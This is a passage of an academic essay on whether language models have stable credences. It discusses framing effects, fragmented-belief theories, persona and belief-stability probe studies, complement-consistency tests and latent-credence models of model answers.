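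Changed information can explain some of these cases. The model whose credences were 0.75 in an operation's success and 0.40 in its failure is one example, if the questions came in separate conversations. The question about failure might suggest that the person asking had reason to worry, so the model could coherently have a credence of 0.75 in success in one conversation and 0.60 in the other. This explanation fails if the model gives both numbers in reply to a single message, because they then rest on the same evidence. It is also implausible if the text states the probability and the model reports a different number.

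To tell the explanations apart, researchers could combine requests for advice with bets, using the earlier choice between a ticket on an operation's success and a ticket on a draw from an urn. The description of the operation uses gain wording in one version and loss wording in the other, without stating its chance of success. Since the prizes are equal, a change in how the model values failure should not affect the bet. The researchers would then repeat everything after telling the model that a coin toss had decided the wording. The predictions are as follows, if only one thing changes and the leaked information concerns the chance of success:

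| Does the answer differ between wordings? | Changed values | Changed information | Changed credence without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advice, wording chosen by coin toss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bet, wording chosen by coin toss | No | No | Yes |

The second half of the design has a precedent in research on people. Leong (2018) had speakers and listeners either cooperate or compete. When they competed, speakers stopped choosing their words according to a reference point, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings. If a model's framing effect comes from similar inferences, it should also shrink when the wording is no longer a reliable signal.

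Because a model might ignore the statement about the coin toss, researchers could also supply the information that the wording might reveal, such as the usual success rate for the operation. Sher and McKenzie describe a similar approach with people. Participants' judgments about which observation best supported a hypothesis depended on how the hypothesis was phrased, apparently because people tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events. Reminding participants which events were rare almost eliminated the framing effect. If a model's advice still changed with the wording after it had this information, but its bets did not, changed values would be the best remaining explanation.

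## The view that a belief belongs to a context or comes in degrees

On the views discussed so far, a model has either one stable credence in a proposition or none. Some philosophers deny that these are the only two options for people, and their reasons may also apply to language models. One proposal is that a mind holds several separate bodies of belief, and the situation determines which one guides behaviour. Another is that someone can be partway between believing something and not believing it.

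### Separate bodies of belief

Most formal theories represent a person's beliefs with a single credence function, which has to explain everything the person does. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that this doesn't work even for ordinary memory. If someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If they ask whether the name was Gretl, she immediately says yes. A single credence in "Gretl", whether high or low, can explain only one of these responses.

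Sometimes a person's beliefs conflict outright. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. Egan points out that people in this position act on one consistent picture in some situations and on a different one in others. They don't act as if their town were geometrically impossible, as a single inconsistent set of beliefs would suggest. Egan therefore compares belief to an atlas rather than a single map. In the simplest version, a person's overall state is a set of pairs, each pairing a credence function with the type of context in which it guides behaviour.

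Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use an access table to pair circumstances with the information a person has available in them. In one example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. The table has one row for recognising the culprit and another for describing him. It has to include the circumstances because a second witness might do the reverse, and "confused about the beard" would describe both witnesses equally well.

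A table of this kind, with one row for each question, could describe the model whose credences were 0.75 in an operation's success and 0.40 in its failure. Each row is coherent by itself, but the two rows conflict with each other.

Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, apply a similar idea directly to gain-loss wording. Physicians tend to favour surgery for some lung cancer patients if 90 percent survive the first month, but not if 10 percent die in it. To explain this, Berto and Özgün distinguish active beliefs, which are in working memory, from passive ones, which are in long-term memory. They also give every proposition a topic in addition to the possibilities in which it is true. An agent actively believes a proposition if two conditions hold:

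- The information in working memory rules out every possibility in which the proposition is false.
- The proposition's topic is part of what the agent is currently thinking about.

A physician who has just read the survival rate has information that rules out any death rate other than 10 percent. But if the physician isn't thinking about mortality, the second condition fails, so the physician doesn't actively believe that 10 percent die, despite understanding both concepts and passively believing that the two figures are equivalent.

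In a language model, the context window might correspond to working memory and the weights to long-term memory. But two of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account poorly. In Berto and Özgün's logic, the word "not" adds no topic, so "the investment will not pay off" has the same topic as "the investment will pay off". Zhang and colleagues' loss wording used this kind of negation and still changed the advice. Their instruction to identify both probabilities should have made both active, yet much of the framing effect remained. The account may work better for the disease problem, where "saved" and "die" plausibly differ in topic. Berto and Özgün accept that framing can also work in other ways, such as through word order.

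Their passive beliefs are also a poor substitute for a stable credence, because the logic covers only all-or-nothing belief and pools everything in long-term memory. If two memories contradict each other, the agent passively believes every proposition on any topic it understands. Egan's atlas avoids this by keeping conflicting maps apart. Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that this separation can even be useful, because it stops errors from an unreliable source from spreading to the agent's other beliefs.

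### Partway to believing

Eric Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, argues that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. He favours a dispositional account, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways people regard as characteristic of that belief. Someone can have many of these dispositions and lack others. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the example of people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if this were false.

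Being in between believing and not believing something is different from having a credence of 0.5 in it. As Elga and Rayo note, a witness who was unsure about the beard would hesitate, whereas the witness in their example is confident both times. Similarly, a model that gives an event a probability of 0.9 under gain wording and 0.3 under loss wording averages 0.6, but it would bet very differently from a model that gives 0.6 under both.

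Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that Schwitzgebel has not shown that degrees of belief cannot account for such cases. Perhaps a person has one ordinary belief state at a time that shifts with the circumstances. Elga and Rayo answer this kind of proposal by arguing that something about the person before the question is asked must explain why each question produces the belief it does, and that describing it requires something like an access table. For a language model, it is hard to tell a shifting belief state from an access table, because the model's fixed weights determine what each prompt produces.

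### Whose belief it would be

If belief depends on context, the believer could be the trained model (which is the same in every conversation), an instance (the model together with the text in its context window), or a persona (the character the model plays). The choice affects what counts as inconsistent. If each instance is a separate believer, different answers in two conversations need not be irrational. Researchers can measure how much instances of one model differ in their credences.

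In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether a model that plays a character also comes to represent that character's claims as true. They used 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures such as Darwin and five were typical people of an era. For each persona, they compared two kinds of false statement on matched topics, with 120 of each kind. The persona would have accepted one kind, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rejected the other. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

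They produced the personas in four ways. Two left the model's weights unchanged. The researchers either described the character in a system prompt or put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the context. The other two trained the model, either by fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character or through more thorough character training based on a written description of the persona's voice and worldview. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

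The researchers then used a truth probe to score each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation and objected that many experts disagree, to see whether the model would defend it. They used a separate question to test whether the model reasoned from the claim. The table gives the results for the three methods that changed the weights.

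| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Claims defended (%) | Claims used in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The last row uses different false claims from the other two rows, and its probe shift was measured on statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them.

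Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers changed how it spoke much more than which claims it defended. It answered questions about its identity in character 98.4 percent of the time, but it withdrew most of the false claims when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 64.9 percent of the true claims that the persona would have accepted, so it was not giving way to every objection. The role did have some effect on what the model defended, since it defended only 0.5 percent of the matched falsehoods that the persona would have rejected.

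Fine-tuning raised the average probe score of the claims the persona would have accepted by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The final score seems to place these claims almost halfway to true, but the probe may be responding to how plausible these old theories sound, a possibility that Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. A statement's probe score also predicted only weakly whether the model would defend it, with a correlation of 0.21.

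The three rows of the table describe three different sets of weights, so they don't show how instances of one model differ. The evidence on instances comes from the system prompts and the biographical questions. Sturgeon and colleagues report that these changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. This suggests that on well-known facts the belief, if there is one, belongs to the trained model and not to the persona. The result may not extend to questions without a settled answer, such as whether an operation will succeed, where a prompt could change the model's estimate more. More thorough training can change the representation more than prompts do, but it does so by changing the trained model itself.

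### Measuring how well a belief survives

A different experiment measures stability across many contexts and gives each belief a score. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a belief must remain sufficiently probable given anything the believer has not rejected. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) makes this all-or-nothing requirement a matter of degree. Its method has five steps.

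1. They train a three-way probe to distinguish statements that are true, false or neither. The "neither" statements are about invented things, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". For each new statement, the probe gives three probabilities that add up to one.
2. If "true" has the highest probability, the statement counts as one of the model's beliefs. If "false" has the highest, the model rejects the statement, and if "neither" does, the model suspends judgement.
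3. The belief threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. It can be below 0.5, because the highest of three probabilities can be as low as about one third.
4. For each belief P, they take every other statement x that the model does not reject and enter the sentence "Given x, P". Another probe, which they train on sentences of this form, estimates the probability of P given x.
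5. The stability of P is the share of these statements under which its probability stays above the threshold:

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". Its weakest belief is "Surat is in India", at 0.50, so t is 0.50. It suspends judgement on "Oslo is in Sweden" and on the statement about Norminsk. The table shows invented results for step 4.

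| Statement added | Paris is in France | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.88 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.89 | – |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Surat is in India | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Stability | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The two beliefs are equally strong when considered alone, but the one about Oslo is less stable because the model hasn't ruled out a competing claim.

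Dies and colleagues applied the method to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three domains. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. After allowing for that probability, the same beliefs still tended to be unusually fragile in different models, so the scores are not just random noise.

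The scores may be weaker evidence of conflicts between beliefs than the Oslo example suggests. Most of the added statements are presumably irrelevant to the belief, just as the location of Surat is irrelevant to Oslo. A coherent agent would ignore them. When an irrelevant statement pushes a probability below the threshold, either the extra text has disturbed the model's representation or the probe works poorly on longer sentences. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the scores depends on the probe and on how they estimate conditional probabilities.

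They also checked the scores against behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then questioned its answer three times with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?" Movement is the average size of the change in the probability of the model's first answer from one step to the next. If that probability goes from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.90 and then 0.80, the movement is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.08.

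Less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 in the three domains. The 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below it in one. The direction is fairly consistent, but stability only weakly predicts how a particular model will respond to doubt. High stability isn't always desirable, since a model that kept a false belief regardless of the evidence would also score as highly stable.

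Unfamiliar text in a prompt changes models' answers more than familiar text does. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 models in the same three domains. They put 100 statements in the prompt and then asked whether a further statement, which was true, was true, false or neither. Some prompts used well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used invented names that the models were unlikely to have seen. The models generally withdrew more of the true statements they had previously accepted after reading the unfamiliar material than after reading the well-known fiction. With the unfamiliar material, they often withdrew more than half.

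"Familiar" and "unfamiliar" here describe the added text, not the belief under test. A list of 100 statements about places that don't exist may also suggest that the whole exercise is fictional, which would make "neither" a more reasonable answer. The researchers also found greater instability with unfamiliar material in a probe experiment, but there they relabelled the made-up statements as true and retrained the probe, which changes the measuring instrument and not the model.

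These studies vary the role, the surrounding text or the pressure on the model, but none rewords a claim about gains as an equivalent claim about losses. A comparable score for framing would be the share of equivalent wordings under which a credence stays above the threshold. We can't infer it from the existing scores, because a belief might survive repeated doubt and still change with the wording.

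### Whether any inconsistency would count as belief

Attaching beliefs to contexts can make inconsistency too easy to explain. If a model gives one claim twenty different probabilities under twenty wordings, we can attribute twenty bodies of belief to it and call each one coherent. Egan accepts that a theory that can fit any behaviour this way explains nothing, and he considers the right limits on such attributions an urgent open question.

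Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, makes the more basic objection that fragments don't help explain or predict behaviour. Defenders of fragmentation say that people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But Norby argues that a fragment is active only in the sense that it guides behaviour, so this means that people act as if something is true when they are disposed to act as if it is true. Psychologists could discover which cues bring out which behaviour, but they could then use those discoveries to predict behaviour without referring to fragments.

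Elga and Rayo respond by limiting the number of rows in the table. The contexts should be narrow enough to account for as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This meets Norby's objection if each row predicts several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.60 in an operation's success in loss-worded conversations and 0.75 in gain-worded ones. If offered the same prize for either bet, it should prefer to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100 in the loss-worded conversations, and on the operation's success in the gain-worded ones. In the loss-worded conversations, it should also have a credence of 0.40 in failure, and at most 0.60 in the operation succeeding and the patient going home within a week. A list of cues that change the model's answers would not predict all this. If the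 model needed a new credence for every question, the table would be useless and we would have no reason to call its answers beliefs.

The evidence on choices counts against the simplest table, which has one row for gain wording and one for loss wording. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, paraphrases that kept the same gain or loss wording could still greatly change the size of the framing effect. A defender of this table could reply that the options were nearly tied, so small disturbances had large effects. Adding a row for each paraphrase would be a worse reply, because the table would then no longer predict anything.

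Researchers also have to fix the contexts before they know the results, because if they chose them after seeing a model's answers, they could explain any result. If each conversation has its own body of belief, the probabilities a model gives for success and failure in the same conversation should add up to one, but they need not if the body of belief depends on the wording of each question. Egan allows for conflicts at a single moment, as when a chess player plays expertly while giving sincere but terrible advice.

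Norby's other objection concerns pretence. Suppose you say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know his tooth isn't gold, but I act as if it were for the rest of the conversation, to keep it moving. If acting on a claim in one context were enough for belief, I would count as believing that the tooth is gold, and a model playing Darwin would count as believing what it says about the aether.

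Elga and Rayo avoid this result because they deny that having information available in one context is enough for belief. They would attribute a belief only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour we associate with it. The fine-tuned personas mostly fail this test, since they defended about one in seven of the old theories and reasoned from about one in three. By the same standard, a probability that a model gives only in reply to one question worded in terms of losses is not a belief. The case for belief is much stronger when the probability also guides the model's bets and later reasoning, in that conversation and in similar ones.

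## Whether stated probabilities change when a claim is reworded

Asking a model how likely something is tests its credence more directly than asking for advice, because a probability should not depend on how desirable each outcome is. Researchers usually test for complement consistency by asking for the probability of a claim in one conversation and of its negation in another, then checking whether the two add up to one. They don't need to know whether the claim is true.

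### Three small open models

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran this test on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B while studying simulations of public opinion, in which copies of a model play people who exchange probabilities. Each request contained a claim, the character's current probability for it and the probabilities reported by other characters. To state the opposite claim, the researchers replaced every probability p with 1 − p. For example, "The token is red" came with a starting probability of 0.25 and reports of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, while "The token is blue" came with 0.75 and reports of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The researchers specified in the prompt that the token was either red or blue, so both requests contained the same information.

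Qwen's paired answers added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 requests from a running simulation, and to 1.19 across 48 real fact-checking claims. On a controlled set of 24 situations with exactly two outcomes, all three models' paired answers also failed to add up to one, and the gap was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase.

Chance variation doesn't explain the failures, because the averages of 80 answers to each request still did not add up to one. Trouble with the word "not" doesn't fully explain them either, because the main test avoided the word, and replacing "is blue" with "is not red" widened the gap for Qwen and Llama but narrowed it for Gemma.

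When the prompt included an exact record of what had happened, Qwen's errors were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The probabilities in 215 of the 288 pairs added up to exactly one. The average gap over all pairs was 0.17, so the other 73 must have missed by about 0.67 on average. Errors that large look more like confusion about which outcome the claim describes than a slight tendency to agree.

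The prompts also supplied a starting probability and other people's opinions, so the answers show how a model updates a character's position. Imel and Qi caution against treating the numbers as the model's own beliefs without further evidence.

### A credence plus a lean towards agreement

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.79 and its opposite 0.39, which add up to 1.18, like Qwen's average pair. On the distortion view, the model might have a stable credence c in the claim and a constant lean a towards agreeing with whatever claim it reads:

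c + a = 0.79

(1 − c) + a = 0.39

Adding the equations gives 1 + 2a = 1.18, so the lean is 0.09 and the credence is 0.70. The model would then be overstating both probabilities by 0.09.

As with the earlier example of a bias towards "yes", one pair of answers cannot confirm this account, because the same pair also fits a credence of 0.71 and a lean that multiplies the odds by 1.55. The two accounts predict different answers for a claim with a credence of 0.95. Adding 0.09 would give an impossible probability of 1.04, while multiplying the odds would give about 0.97 for the claim and 0.08 for its opposite.

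A third wording can test whether the lean is constant, because it adds an answer without adding an unknown. If the lean is always 0.09, a paraphrase of the original claim should also receive 0.79. Using many claims also provides a test. Ten claims and their opposites give twenty answers but only eleven unknowns, ten credences and one lean, and each pair of answers should add up to 1.18 if the lean is constant. Smolin and Wilder similarly fit a single credence to many answers.

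A constant lean towards agreement doesn't explain Qwen's answers to the fact-checking claims. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.35 on average when the evidence supported the original claim, but to 1.02 when the evidence refuted it. Sums for the refuted claims still differed from one by 0.29 on average. Some were well above one and others well below, and a constant lean towards agreement can't push any sum below one. In the simulation, restoring the source text to the prompt lowered Qwen's average sum from 1.18 to 0.89, which reversed the lean. Some of the scatter in the fact-checking sums may come from inexact negations, since the researchers wrote them themselves and a few differ from the original claims in tense or modality.

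Imel and Qi also tried to repair inconsistent pairs by averaging the first answer with one minus the second. For the pair above, this gives (0.79 + 0.61)/2 = 0.70, the credence we would infer from a constant lean. But the method makes any pair consistent, whatever caused the inconsistency. If a model gave 0.9 to both a claim and its opposite, the repaired answer would be 0.5, even if the model had no view.

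### Two ways of reading the same model

The size and even the direction of the failure depend on how researchers obtain the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 short texts that each fit exactly one of three labels. In one set, a premise either entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

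Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, answered these questions with its reasoning mode off. One method compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, and the other asked the model to write down its probabilities. The probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1. The first-token sums were off by 0.293 on average and the written sums by 0.122, with mean sums of 0.74 and 1.05 respectively. Judged by first-token probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. In its written answers, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47.

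Both readings could reflect a single credence, but then at least one method distorts it. We also can't use a bias measured with one method to correct the other. The written answers look more coherent partly because they are coarse. About 70 percent were either 0.05 or 0.95, so most pairs summed to nearly one, while the rest could be far from it.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, the TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average gap was 0.064, about five times the gap that variation between identical requests would produce.

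A test of constant lean needs three wordings, and the question about the other two labels is the third. Because exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for "Is it X?" and 2/3 for each of the other two questions. The table shows how far the actual averages were from these values.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, written |
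|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 1/3 | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| Is it not X? | 2/3 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 2/3 | −0.043 | −0.232 | Not asked |

If each system shifted its credence by a constant amount, the numbers in each column would be the same. A more flexible rule might shift high and low credences by different amounts, but it would still give "not X" and "Y or Z" the same probability, because they describe the same event. Jev's averages for those two questions differ by 0.050 and Qwen's first-token averages by 0.063.

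Jev's gap also depended on its confidence. It averaged 0.142 when Jev's answer about a label was near 0.5 and 0.018 when the answer was close to 0 or 1. A bias that multiplied the odds by a fixed factor would also shrink the gap somewhat near 0 and 1, but the gap in log-odds would stay constant. Instead, it fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

The experiment did not include ordinary paraphrases, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is specific to negation. Jev's answers to the two wordings of the same event differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its gap under negation. Some of the negation gap may therefore come from general sensitivity to phrasing.

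### What a lean towards "yes" consists of

A model may favour "yes" because it prefers the word, because the word comes first in the list of options, or because it prefers to endorse what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The questions are about approval, not likelihood, but the arithmetic is the same as for a credence and a lean. Let p₊ be how often a model endorses an action when that requires answering "yes" to "Do you approve?", and p₋ how often it does so when that requires "no" to "Do you oppose?". Then:

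stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" 79 percent of the time to the first question and 39 percent of the time to the second, where "no" endorses the action. It then endorses the action in 79 percent of cases under the first wording and 61 percent under the second. Its stance is the average of these rates, 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its pull towards "yes" is the difference between the rates, 0.18, which is twice the lean of 0.09 that separates each rate from the average.

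Huang varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, which separates the effect of an answer's position from the effect of the word. He then replaced the words with the labels A and B, and varied which label meant "yes" and which came first. He uses the term "verdict attachment" for any preference for the affirmative answer that remains regardless of its label or position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a strong pull towards "no", with a total of −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, while verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had a total pull of only −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42 when the labels were A and B, the largest of any model. In ordinary yes-or-no questions, a pull away from the word "yes" may have hidden its preference for the affirmative verdict. A model can therefore have a large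 bias even when the gap between reversed questions is small.

The pull was widest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. To account for this, Huang fitted the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the function that probes use to turn a total into a value between 0 and 1. The stance θ comes from separate numerical ratings, m is how far the wording moves the model, and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. If m/s is 1, a model with a stance of 0 endorses the action in 73 percent of cases under one wording and 27 percent under the other. If θ/s is 4, the figures are 99 and 95 percent. The same underlying shift thus produces a gap of 46 points in one case and 4 in the other, so a constant lean need not look constant in the answers.

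These results give some support to the distortion view. Stances from logically equivalent rating questions typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, while the pull in yes-or-no answers reached 0.91. When models described their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the results agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). A model can therefore have a fairly stable stance even when its yes-or-no answers are unstable. However, these stances concern what to do, and estimates of how likely something is may behave differently.

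### Tests on frontier models

Several consistency tests cover frontier models, but none described here compares gain wording with loss wording. Potash asked seven models, in separate conversations, for probabilities that should add up to one, such as those of a claim and its negation. The median gap was 0.02 or less for every model, 0.003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and zero to three decimal places for GPT-6.1 Sol. A median can be small even when a minority of gaps are large, and the models could work out answers from records in the prompts.

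Larger inconsistencies appeared when the probabilities had to agree through an intermediate fact, such as whether a news source was careful. In every model except GLM 5.3, a bias shared across questions accounted for at most a sixth of the mean squared inconsistency that persisted across phrasings. The rest varied from question to question, so Potash concludes that a fixed correction would not remove the inconsistency.

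In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) ran 553 sessions in which GPT-5 judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states in the 2020 US election. The sum of its probabilities for the two candidates in a state differed from 1 by only 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for people. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. Its answer for the first candidate in a state was therefore always visible when it judged the second, so it could simply subtract that answer from 100.

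Models can give much more consistent probabilities when they see their earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on 30 sets of questions about future events. Some sets described one event in two ways that should get the same probability, some covered outcomes whose probabilities should add up to one, and some compared a broader event with a narrower one that should be no more likely. When each question came in a separate conversation, the models broke these rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma-4-31B failed in one of the 30 sets.

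Filbry and colleagues infer that models have no persistent representation shared across separate conversations. That fits both the view that models have no stable credence and the view that belief belongs to a context. But their measure is strict because, in principle, any difference between two probabilities for the same event allows bets that guarantee a loss. Small random variations could therefore account for many of the failures. The contrast with Potash's results may also reflect the questions. His prompts provided evidence to reason from, while forecasts about politics or film ratings require a model to estimate much more.

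Coherence also governs how a credence should change with new evidence. Suppose a model thinks a machine has a 0.5 chance of having a fault, and that a warning light has a 0.8 chance of coming on if there is a fault and a 0.2 chance if there isn't. If the light comes on, Bayes' rule requires the model to raise its credence in the fault to 0.8. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of internal consistency. According to Filbry and colleagues, it compares a model's updated probabilities for four hypotheses with those implied by the model's own starting probabilities and its estimates of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Going by the paper's title, models do not consistently pass.

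Some failures of this kind may be unfinished calculations, not conflicting beliefs. In one problem from Filbry and colleagues, the correct updated probability was 0.967. Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. Other failures are asymmetric. Zeng and Zhang (2026, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*) found that models reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matched signs that it was improving. This resembles the greater weight people give to losses in prospect theory, but it is not a framing effect, because worsening and improving breathing are different facts.

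### Adding up to one without a stable credence

People's probability judgments can depend on the description and still satisfy complement consistency. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explain how in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge a description of an event by its support, the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

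P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Suppose "the operation will succeed" has a support of 7 and "the operation will fail" has a support of 3. The probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. If the second description becomes "the operation will fail because of infection, bleeding or some other cause", more ways of failing come to mind, and its support might rise to 5. The probability of failure is then 5/12, or 0.42, and that of success is 0.58. Each pair adds up to one, but the probability of the same event has risen by 0.12. Complement consistency is therefore necessary for a stable credence but not sufficient, and even GPT-5's near-perfect score would not show that its probabilities are independent of wording.

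The human average gap of 0.248 is compatible with support theory because it averages the size of each error without regard to direction. Independent, normally distributed errors in people's answers, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, would produce a gap of that size even if the sums averaged exactly one.

Support theory also predicts that separate judgments of three or more exclusive possibilities will add up to more than one, and that listing the possibilities an event includes will raise its probability. Jev's answers to the three single-label questions added up to 1.14, but Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities added up to only 0.71. Both systems gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", although support theory predicts a higher one. These models did not simply copy from human writing the way people's probabilities depend on descriptions.

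## Whether one hidden credence predicts answers to differently framed questions

When a change of wording changes a model's choice, the choice alone can't show whether the credence behind it changed. Smolin and Wilder, who infer a credence from many answers at once, relate a choice to a credence by

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(c/(1 − c))

Here q is how often the model acts, for example by recommending an operation, and c is its credence that the operation will succeed. The number b measures how strongly its choices respond to its credence, and a measures how inclined it is to act when that credence is 0.5.

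Suppose b is 1, and a model recommends the operation in 90 percent of runs under gain wording and 30 percent under loss wording. If a is 0 under both wordings, q equals c, so the credence fell from 0.90 to 0.30. But a constant credence of 0.5 fits the choices equally well if a fell from 2.20 to −0.85. In that case, switching to loss wording raised the decision threshold, the credence above which the model usually recommends the operation, from 0.10 to 0.70.

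Repeating the same question only makes the 90 and 30 percent estimates more precise. Asking other kinds of question is more useful, as in the earlier design that combined advice with bets. A real fall in credence should also change the model's bets and its stated probability, while a higher threshold for recommendations should change neither. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly combines stated beliefs with values estimated from choices to separate a model's factual errors from misaligned preferences.

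Each of these answers could have its own distortion, such as a bias towards agreement, so researchers again need more answers than unknowns. If they ask sixteen questions about each of 500 patients, they get 8,000 answers and have to estimate only 500 credences and a few numbers for each question.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder used this design with nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose three domains with 500 cases in each:

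- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, judging from a profile that lists age, blood pressure history, diabetes and similar facts. The profiles come from an American health survey.
- Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles: whether a particular player is secretly a werewolf, judging from the transcript of a game between frontier models.
- Social science: whether the average answer to a survey question will be higher in one condition of an experiment than in the other.

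The models answered each question in a separate conversation and wrote out their reasoning first. Three of the 16 questions were about likelihood, which the model gave as a number, a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. Another called for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The other 12 also called for a decision, but specified in one of three ways when to act. The table shows these three ways for kidney screening.

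| Wording | What the prompt specified |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent |
| Error cost | Missing a patient with the disease costs 4 times as much as screening one without it |
| Bet | Accepting gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

All three wordings imply the same rule for an agent that maximises expected value. Accepting the bet is worth 4c − (1 − c) points on average, which is positive when the credence c is above 0.20. Under the error-cost wording, failing to screen has an expected loss of 4c and screening has an expected loss of 1 − c, so the threshold is again 0.20. Each wording came in four versions, with thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

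Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers for a case depend on one hidden number, the latent credence. They point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are complicated enough, so they kept the rules simple. Each yes-or-no question has its own a and b in the formula above, and b must be positive, so a higher credence can never make the model less likely to act. The stated probability must equal the latent credence on average, which fixes the scale.

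### Predicting held-out answers

The researchers estimated a and b for each question on one set of cases and tested predictions on others. For each test case, they inferred the latent credence from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction orders correctly, where 0.5 is chance.

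In the most capable models, concordance was between 0.80 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. The strongest models' results count against the view that no stable belief lies behind the answers, because on that view the predictions should have failed.

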